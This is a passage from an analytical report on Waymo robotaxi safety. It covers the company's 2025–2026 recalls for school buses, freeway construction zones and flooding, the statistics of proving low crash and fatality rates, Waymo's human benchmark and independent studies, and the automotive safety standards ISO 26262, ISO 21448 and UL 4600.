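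By late January the Austin school district had recorded about two dozen violations, only a handful of them after the update. If most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update, many of them must be from February and March, from other cities or from records that Waymo gave the agency. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that a majority came after the update, but gives no counts by city or month.

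Waymo's reply is fairly strong evidence that something improved in the spring. If citations had continued at four every seven school weeks, the company would have received about 11 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November. The chance of receiving none would be about one in 100,000, assuming that the events were independent and that cameras and police kept recording them as before. However, the improvement could have come from changes made after the November 2025 hotfix, such as better instructions for remote agents, so the original remedy could have been inadequate even if the cars now stop properly.

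### Closed ramps, then cones

Waymo's freeway errors began with planned closures. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. In its amended filing for recall 26E035, Waymo told NHTSA that it had restricted freeway driving until it introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

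Those measures suited planned closures, which a company can add to its maps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the work zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. If the planner rates a closed lane as safer than the traffic beside it, the car may enter the lane even after detecting the cones.

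Elliot Slade, a passenger on a Waymo ride from San Mateo to San Francisco in May, told CBS News that lanes were merging and cars were "all over the place" as the car approached a freeway construction zone (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). He said it then sped through the zone with police chasing it and eventually left the freeway for a residential area. His description would fit a car avoiding the merging traffic, but Waymo didn't identify the rides or the other hazards in its filing.

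The school-bus defect was also a mistake about priorities, because the software ranked clearing the way for a priority vehicle above staying stopped for the bus. Each remedy reordered one pair of goals, which can't help if the software doesn't recognise the bus's signals or the closed lane.

Waymo's freeway remedy went beyond changing priorities. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and to slow the car whenever it detected that it might be inside one. Slowing down reduces the danger to workers even after the car has wrongly entered a zone. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

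Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, started returning them to freeways nine days later, on 25 June, and finished the updates on 29 June. Ordinary driverless trips could have provided almost no evidence about the update in those nine days, because Waymo had paused them on freeways. The company must have relied on simulation, replayed logs or supervised driving, and it reported no test results in the filing.

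### The same error in the autumn

Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three on 9 November, according to Rivers' account of the filing for recall 26E086. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the last three came three days after Waymo changed its ODD to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. Waymo said none of the 11 events involved a collision or injury.

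Waymo's two filings describe at least 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, so the rate per mile could still have fallen. Waymo had expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Outsiders can't separate the effect of the repair from that of the expansion without knowing how many closures the cars encountered in each period.

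Fifteen of these 24 events happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same set of cones. The statistical test of a repair described earlier assumes independent events, so it would greatly overstate the evidence from seven cars entering one closure. A company that detects the first car's mistake could keep the rest of its fleet off that stretch, but the public accounts don't give the times between entries, so it is unclear how many of the 15 events Waymo could have prevented this way.

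The cause is unclear too. The June remedy may have missed some kinds of closure from the start, or a later release may have undone part of it, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. The events Rivers lists begin on 1 October, three months after the remedy was complete. If the cars had made no such errors over the summer, that would suggest a regression, but the starting date may only reflect the period Waymo chose to review.

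On 11 November, before the failures had been diagnosed, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited two incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

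Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but the last group of three cars in accounts of the recall filing is from 9 November. Either Potter's date is wrong or Waymo's cars entered closures in groups of three twice in five days. If the Burlingame incident happened on 5 November, it came before the latest restriction and can't be evidence that the restriction failed.

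Potter dates the Interstate 280 incident to 6 November. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and video shows an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down. This was a different kind of error from driving between cones. Waymo's June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but these accounts don't place the police operation in one, so the update may not have covered it.

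Waymo stopped freeway service in its other markets as well and kept its cars on ordinary streets. On 19 November it filed the new recall for 4,488 vehicles. The June recall had covered 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth-generation system, while the new one also includes vehicles with the sixth. Waymo told reporters that in "unusual circumstances" a car could enter a closed lane and continue driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had no software remedy by 30 November.

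### Restrictions that let some errors through

The flooded-road recall followed a similar course. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car drove into deep water. Waymo restricted its cars that day and filed the recall on 6 May. About two weeks later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported. NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy, which the company was still developing.

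| Failure and recall number | First event in the filing | Measures before a full repair | Software repair complete | Known later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 25E084 | 22 September 2025 | None known | 17 November 2025 | At least four violations in Austin by late January 2026 |
| Flooded roads, 26E026 | 20 April 2026 | Limits based on weather and maps | Not when Waymo filed in May | Cars in flooded areas in May |
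| Freeway construction zones, 26E035 | 11 April 2026 | Freeway restrictions | 29 June 2026 | 11 closed-lane events in October and November |
| Closed freeway lanes, 26E086 | October 2026 | Partial restriction, then no freeways | Not by 30 November 2026 | None known since the full pause |
| Manual traffic control, 26E087 | 8 May 2026 | None known | 6 November 2026 | None known |

A partial restriction works only if the company knows where the hazard will be. Water can rise on a road that was forecast to be safe, and a crew can close a lane that was scheduled to be open. Keeping every car off freeways doesn't require predicting closures, but it makes some trips longer and more expensive.

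School buses are easier to predict than floods or roadworks. The Austin district gave Waymo fixed hours, and pausing service during those hours would have kept Waymo's driverless cars away from nearly all the district's buses. But Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service each school day, including the morning and evening peaks. It could instead have avoided only the streets with bus stops at pick-up times, if the district had shared its routes. Waymo restricted its cars promptly for floods and freeways, so it evidently accepted the principle of restricting service. It seems to have judged the school-bus defect less dangerous or the loss of service too great, but it has not published the risk analysis that its safety committee began on 30 October.

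Waymo began sending out the update for manual traffic control in mid-September, about four months after the 8 May crash, according to AutoSpies. It finished on 6 November, the date Potter gives for the Interstate 280 incident. The recall concerns officers' commands at junctions, so the repair may not help when a patrol car is controlling traffic on a freeway. The lack of known failures since then is weak evidence that the repair works, because it had been complete for less than a month at the end of November, and a car that ignores an officer without hitting anything leaves little public record.

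California will consider lifting its freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel who can intervene if a car heads for the cones. These tests could measure the share of closures that the new software handles correctly without help, a figure the June filing did not include. To guard against another fix that works only in some situations, the tests should include unplanned closures, moved cones and lanes where traffic is merging heavily.

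## Measuring safety when serious crashes are rare

Americans drive about 90 million miles for each road death, so a robotaxi fleet could cover tens of millions of miles without a death and still be no safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with no human behind the wheel. That is enough to show that they have far fewer serious-injury crashes than the average driver on similar city streets but, on the figures Waymo publishes, not enough to show the same for deaths.

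### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of a fatal crash in every mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

This probability falls to 5% when Fn = ln 20, which is about 3. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, its true rate is therefore probably below 3/n, because any higher rate would have made that result less than 5% likely. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A million miles without a fatal crash would establish only that the rate is probably below 3 per million miles, a limit about 275 times the human death rate.

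Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Both worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Waymo's much larger fleet now drives that far in about 16 months.

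Each death increases the requirement. The table extends the calculation using the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of independent rare events.

| Deaths during the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million |
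| 3 | 7.75/n | 711 million |

The company has to choose the mileage in advance. If it keeps driving until the bound falls below the human rate, a fleet that is no better than human drivers has more than a 5% chance of passing.

Measuring the rate takes far more miles than showing it is below a limit. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer would need about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. To prove a given improvement over human drivers, a developer needs about

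n = λ₁ [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the true rate of the self-driving cars. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, the test requires 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 cuts this to 5 billion, but the test would then miss a real 20% improvement half the time. For cars that are only 5% safer, the test requires 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates.

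A large improvement is much easier to prove. The formula becomes unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths, but the table above still applies. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, it would average 1.26 deaths in 578 million miles and have an 87% chance of two or fewer. At its present pace, Waymo would reach that mileage around the end of 2027.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's progress is consistent with this, because the company got most of its miles by running a public taxi service. Importance sampling can estimate the rate of rare crashes with far fewer miles, but only in simulation. On the road, developers can prove an improvement sooner by counting injuries instead of deaths, because injuries are more common. Using a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, Kalra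 and Paddock calculated that proving a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles, compared with 11 billion for deaths.

### Which miles count

All these calculations assume that the cars and the way people use them stay the same. Jones (2025) quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini on this assumption in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. In practice, a developer changes its software many times while it accumulates the miles, and often changes the cities and roads where its cars drive.

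If Waymo drove 4 million miles a week and replaced its software every four weeks, each release would cover 16 million miles. If a release had no serious-injury crashes over that distance, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its crash rate at about 0.19 per million miles, barely below Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21. The same distance without a death would tell us almost nothing about the release's fatality rate.

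A long cumulative record can therefore hide a bad release. If one release were no safer than the human benchmark, it would cause about three serious-injury crashes in its four weeks in use. Adding those crashes to Waymo's record would change the reported reduction from 95% to about 90%, which still looks excellent. An update can introduce a new danger, as the August 2025 release did when it made Waymo's cars drive off from stopped school buses.

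Waymo replies that researchers commonly combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data into smaller groups makes the results less certain. These points are true, but they support a claim about the fleet's average safety over several years. Waymo accepts that the safety of a new release is a separate question and uses other methods to assess it.

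Miles driven with an old software release still provide some evidence about the safety of a new one. If a replay shows that the new release drives almost exactly as the old one did in 99% of recorded scenes, the old record is good evidence about those scenes. But the other 1% could contain all the new danger, and there is no standard formula for how much to discount the old miles.

The risk per mile also differs between cities. Waymo's benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A mile without such a crash is therefore stronger evidence of safety in San Francisco, but neither city has much snow, so no number of miles there would show how the cars handle it. Speed also matters, because a car at 65 mph has almost seven times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 25 mph. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides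 little evidence about safety on freeways.

The fatality rate for human driving also changes over time. According to Kalra and Paddock, it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because car designs improved. It was about 1.2 in 2024.

### What minor crashes and near misses can predict

Because deaths are so rare, researchers would like to predict them from more common events. The simplest way is to apply a ratio from human drivers' crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, counted crashes on ordinary roads in four urban areas. About one in 69 of the human drivers' injury crashes was fatal. Waymo's driverless cars had 14 injury crashes, so applying the human ratio gives a prediction of 0.2 fatal crashes.

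Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Human drivers often die after leaving the road or speeding through a junction, while Waymo's cars are more often hit from behind, frequently at low speed. In 41% of the Waymo collisions for which the company estimates severity, both vehicles changed speed by less than 1 mph. A fleet could halve the number of these minor collisions without preventing any deaths, or could have many of them and few deaths.

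Near misses have the same limitation. An engineer can record how close each encounter came to a collision and use those measurements to estimate how often collisions will occur. This works if a crash is a slightly worse version of a near miss, as when a car follows too closely and the vehicle ahead brakes. The method gives little warning of a failure like the one in San Francisco in 2023, when Cruise's taxi stopped after the collision and then moved off, dragging the woman it had hit. Her injuries depended on what the taxi did after the collision, which most near misses would not reveal.

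Changes are easier to detect in common events than in rare ones. Waymo's cars have about 60 times as many crashes with any reported injury as crashes with a serious injury. At the usual rate, a software release would have about 11 injury crashes in 16 million miles, and 21 would be a strong reason to investigate. Engineers would still have to read the crash reports to see whether the extra crashes were the kind that could kill someone.

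### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo's researchers published a comparison with human drivers over 56.7 million rider-only miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo applies the same methods to its current figures, which cover nearly five times as many miles. The researchers build the benchmark in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
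2. They count the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes.
3. They raise the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police, according to a national estimate. This multiplies the number by about 1.47.
4. They divide each city into small areas and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

Without the second step, a robotaxi can easily look twice as bad as human drivers who crash at the same rate. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that has one crash in 100 miles should be compared with the rate for each driver, which is the same as its own.

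To illustrate the fourth step with invented figures, suppose drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If people do 20% of their driving downtown, the citywide average is 1.6. If a robotaxi company does 70% of its driving there, the fair benchmark is 3.1, almost twice as high.

Waymo counts its own cars' crashes using the reports it must send to NHTSA. It classifies a crash as serious-injury if a police report records that anyone involved died or had an incapacitating injury. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers also omit them. If a Waymo car braked suddenly and caused two other cars to collide, but nothing hit the Waymo car, the crash would not count.

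Through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the benchmark, and 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. The reduction in injury crashes varies greatly by crash type.

| Crash type | Injury crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing or turning at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
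| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. The cars were hit from behind 40% less often, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference. A car can almost always avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it can do little to prevent being hit from behind except avoid stopping unexpectedly.

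### Three serious crashes

Waymo reports a 95% reduction from the benchmark in crashes with a serious injury or worse, or 55 fewer crashes. The page gives the percentage more precisely as 94.82%, so Waymo had 5.18% of the expected number. The expected number is therefore 55/0.9482, or about 58, which means Waymo had three such crashes. Rounding doesn't affect this count, because two crashes would give a difference of about 37 and four would give about 73.

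The count of three is an inference from the published percentages. The percentages for individual cities are consistent with one crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Waymo (2025) lists downloadable files that give the number of collisions for each outcome and link each crash to its NHTSA report, so readers can check the count and trace the crashes.

| City | Rider-only miles (millions) | Expected serious-injury crashes | Waymo's crashes (inferred) | Chance of so few at the human rate |
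|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.08% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | Almost zero |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.005% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction for each of the last three cities. This is strong evidence in Los Angeles but much weaker evidence in Atlanta, where a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of the same result.

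With three crashes, the 95% Poisson interval for the long-run average runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Compared with the expected 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The interval treats the benchmark as exact, so it accounts for chance but not bias. The billions of miles behind the benchmark can't narrow the interval much, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only three crashes.

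The percentage can also change as records arrive. If Waymo can't get a police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" and doesn't count it as serious. One more serious crash would lower the reduction to 93%, and three more would lower it to 90%.

Earlier updates are probably based on the same three serious-injury crashes. Waymo reported a 92% reduction at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million. Both figures are consistent with three crashes. If so, the percentage rose because the cars drove another 100 million miles without a serious-injury crash, while human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance.

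### Testing the comparison

Critics and researchers have raised several objections, and Waymo or independent researchers have an answer to each. Some of the answers are only partial.

| Objection | Reply | What remains of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| People fail to report many crashes | The benchmark corrects for missing injury crashes, and leaves serious ones uncorrected, which favours human drivers | The correction is a national average and may be wrong for a particular city |
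| Waymo may drive on easier roads | The benchmark excludes freeways and follows Waymo's routes area by area | It doesn't adjust for the time of day |
| Average drivers include drunk and distracted ones | These drivers are part of the traffic that robotaxis would replace | Nobody has mileage for sober, attentive drivers alone |
| The rates ignore fault | Waymo counts every crash, including those that others caused | A rate can't show how often the software made an error |
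| Many robotaxis carry nobody who could get hurt | Injuries to people outside the car count, and airbags deploy in empty cars too | Empty cars still account for part of the fall in injuries |
| Waymo wrote the studies | Journals reviewed the methods, and IIHS reached a similar result | Only Waymo measures its mileage |

The correction for unreported crashes makes a modest difference. Without it, Waymo's injury crashes would be 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%. The serious-injury figure doesn't use the correction.

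Teoh and colleagues dealt with reporting differently. They started with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 incidents involving several companies. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred while a person was driving. The three researchers then read the narratives of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

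Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). Deciding which crashes to count is subjective, and redactions had removed some details. But police were involved less often in the rejected crashes than in the ones kept (16%, compared with 68% for the clearest cases), which suggests that the sorting was sensible.

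The two studies use very different benchmarks in San Francisco. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo uses 6.71. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers its figure to 4.56, still 3.6 times as high. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same adjustment makes the two benchmarks almost identical. The gap in San Francisco is probably due to the areas the studies cover. IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo used the dense city streets where its cars mostly drive.

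Waymo's choice is probably fairer, but San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 serious-injury crashes expected under it. If the serious-injury benchmark there were also 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall to about 34, and Waymo's estimated reduction in these crashes would fall from 95% to 91%. The whole benchmark would have to be more than six times too high before Waymo's three crashes stopped being clear evidence of an improvement. If sober, attentive people had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, Waymo would still have about 90% fewer than they do.

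Using narratives written by Waymo, Teoh and colleagues judged that the company's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. The car was empty in 31 of the 64. Of the crashes with empty cars, 19% involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of those with people on board. Having no one on board therefore reduces injuries, but it can't explain why airbag crashes also fell, by 82%.

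Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for injuries, although by the rule of three its true injury-claim rate could still be as high as about 0.8 per million miles. A second study covered 25.3 million miles and added a comparison with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

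| Claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles | Compared with all human-driven cars | Compared with newer human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | −88% | −86% |
| Bodily injury | −92% | −90% |

The second comparison shows that newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims also give some indication of fault, because insurers generally pay when their own customer was responsible. But Waymo employees helped write both studies, and Waymo's cameras may make it better than an ordinary driver at defeating doubtful claims.

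Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that critics have called for more independent evaluations. The IIHS study partly meets that demand, but two of its authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers, and its Waymo mileage came from the company. Even if Waymo had reported twice its true mileage, the study would still show a 90% reduction in serious-injury crashes. None of these studies counts errors that don't lead to a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

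### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of self-driving cars in NHTSA's reports through the end of 2024. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so if the inferred count is right, at most three of its crashes were fatal.

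In the IIHS data, human drivers in the four urban areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeway, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. As a rough estimate, human drivers with a rate of 2.2 would have had about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles.

| Fatal crashes among Waymo's three | Reduction from the expected six | Chance of so few at the human rate |
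|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 83% | 2% |
| 2 | 67% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 15% |

A record of no more than one fatal crash would already be fairly good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but a record of two or three would not. The expected number of fatal crashes is also uncertain, because the human drivers used faster roads. Only 8% of their crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with nearly half of Waymo's. If streets like Waymo's produce half as many fatal crashes per mile as the roads the human drivers used, the expected number falls to three, and even a record of no fatal crashes would only just reach the 5% significance level.

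Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The company's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes a large reduction in deaths plausible, because the software would replace drivers who may be drunk or speed through red lights. But the simulations included only crashes that humans had caused, so they can't measure deaths from failures that only a machine would have, such as dragging a person after misreading a collision.

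It is therefore reasonable to expect fewer deaths per mile from Waymo's cars on the streets where they have driven, but the published record doesn't yet measure how many fewer. A single fault shared by the whole fleet could also quickly change that expectation, because the calculations assume that crashes are independent.

### What other operators publish

Outsiders can't make a comparable calculation for the other companies. Teoh and colleagues report that NHTSA's crash reports don't include mileage and that companies other than Waymo release little or no mileage data. The researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but couldn't calculate crash rates. Waymo's results don't show how safe its competitors are, because those companies use different sensors and software and drive on different streets.

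Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect monthly mileage for each location, separated by whether a human was supervising. They also want it to keep one clear record per crash and use the same injury scale as the police. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Three researchers read the narratives of 977 incidents by hand, and the number of incidents keeps growing.

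### The child in Santa Monica

A low crash rate doesn't show whether a car drove well on a particular street. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries.

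Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Based on its model, the company also said a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared the child worse injuries.

The human driver in the comparison is going the same speed as the car, 17 mph, when the child appears, so the comparison tests only the reaction. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might already have slowed down.

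Braking equally hard over the same distance always takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. Waymo's car took off at least 17² − 6² = 253, so it would have stopped in time from √253, or about 16 mph. The modelled human took off only 17² − 14² = 93, and would have stopped in time from about 10 mph. Driving at 10 mph would therefore have prevented the collision even with the slower human reaction, while the faster reaction of Waymo's car didn't prevent it at 17 mph. This assumes that the child would have been in the same place.

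NHTSA is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, including how it is meant to behave near schools and whether it keeps to speed limits there. Neither Waymo's model nor its benchmark can test this. Whatever the car's speed, the benchmark presumably counts this collision as one of seven pedestrian injuries, compared with the 93 that human drivers would have caused. A more direct test would measure how fast careful drivers pass the same double-parked cars at the same time of day.

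## Engineering standards and the safety case

Developers can't measure a new release's rate of serious crashes before putting it on the road, so they have to justify the release in some other way. Several engineering standards set out which kinds of failure engineers should look for and what evidence they should keep, but mostly leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers can assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

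### What each standard covers

ISO 26262 deals with component faults. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause, set a safety goal for each one and give the goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous design and testing. The level depends on three ratings: how severe the injuries could be (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard sets the level with a lookup table that is equivalent to adding the ratings. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

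Suppose a computer fault disables a car's main brakes on a freeway, with severity 3 and exposure 4. If most drivers could still stop with the parking brake, the third rating, controllability, might be 2, for a total of 9 and level C. A driverless car has nobody to pull the parking brake, so controllability rises to 3 and the level to D. At level D, random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours, or about 3 billion miles at 30 mph. Engineers can calculate this rate from the known failure rates of the parts, but nobody has similar rates for the ways software can misinterpret a street.

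ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), a draft of one part of the next edition of ISO 26262, excludes the performance of systems that haven't malfunctioned. A broken camera cable that stops a car from seeing a row of cones therefore falls under ISO 26262, while software that doesn't recognise what the cones mean falls under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) also covers remote assistance where it can lead to a hazard, so developers should analyse wrong answers from remote agents, like the one that sent a Waymo car past a school bus. Neither standard covers cyberattacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434.

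The ISO 34502 family of standards covers scenario-based testing, in which engineers describe a scenario in words, turn the description into ranges of values, and choose particular values to test. ISO 34502 sets out the overall process, and related standards cover vocabulary, descriptions of the operational design domain (ODD) and categories of scenario. Choosing the values is hard because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added feature. A lane closure with six features, such as cone spacing, light and the gap to a merging vehicle, and five settings for each has 15,625 combinations. A well-chosen set of 25 tests can include every pair of settings, but only 25 of the 125 combinations of any three features. It could easily miss a failure that requires dim light, widely spaced cones and a merging truck together.

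ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers components that learn from data. It addresses wrong or inadequate outputs as well as hardware and design errors. It gives guidance on setting safety requirements for a learned component, choosing metrics and thresholds, and managing the training data, but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

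Two documents address the driving system as a whole. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers design, testing and operation at Levels 3 and 4, as well as matters outside the car, such as instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. However, ISO exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025, so the system in most of Waymo's fleet is exempt.

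UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is a safety case standard from the US standards body UL. It lists many topics that a developer should consider, and UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, a 2026 SAE paper, argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 aren't enough for Levels 3 to 5 and that UL 4600 and ISO 5083 help to close the gap.

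| Standard | Main concern | Edition and status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Component faults | 2018; ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | 2022; ISO began studying a working draft of a new edition in July 2026 |
| ISO 34502 | Scenario-based testing | 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Learned components | 2024; ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 |
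| ISO/TS 5083 | The automated driving system as a whole | 2025; ISO marked it for revision in December 2025 |
| UL 4600 | The safety case | Third edition, March 2023, which added self-driving trucks |

### A coned-off lane under ISO 21448

Suppose a developer wants to run its driverless taxis on freeways, where road crews sometimes close a lane with cones, as in the closures Waymo's cars entered in 2026. The figures in this example are invented.

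The engineers first specify where the car will drive and what it should do at a closure, then ask what harm it could cause. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that engineers can set a hazardous behaviour aside only if people can generally control the resulting hazards or the hazards cause no harm. Entering a closed lane at 65 mph meets neither condition, because the car has no driver and a worker on foot may have no time to move. The analysis also covers situations outside the ODD, so the developer can't dismiss the hazard by excluding construction zones from the ODD.

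Next, the engineers set an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk may remain. ISO 21448 lists several principles for choosing one. For example, the system should prevent more harm than it causes, or be at least as safe as a comparable existing system, or carry a risk that the developer has reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. The standard's worked example concerns automatic emergency braking, which should not brake needlessly more often than human drivers have rear-end crashes. Engineers find the average distance B between those crashes by dividing the total distance that people drive in a year, M, by the number of crashes, A:

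B = M/A

A developer can limit how often its cars make a given error by multiplying B, the average number of miles human drivers travel per error, by a safety factor. If human drivers wrongly enter closed lanes 100 times in 2 billion freeway miles, B is 20 million miles. With a safety factor of 2, the developer's cars may wrongly enter a closed lane at most once in 40 million freeway miles.

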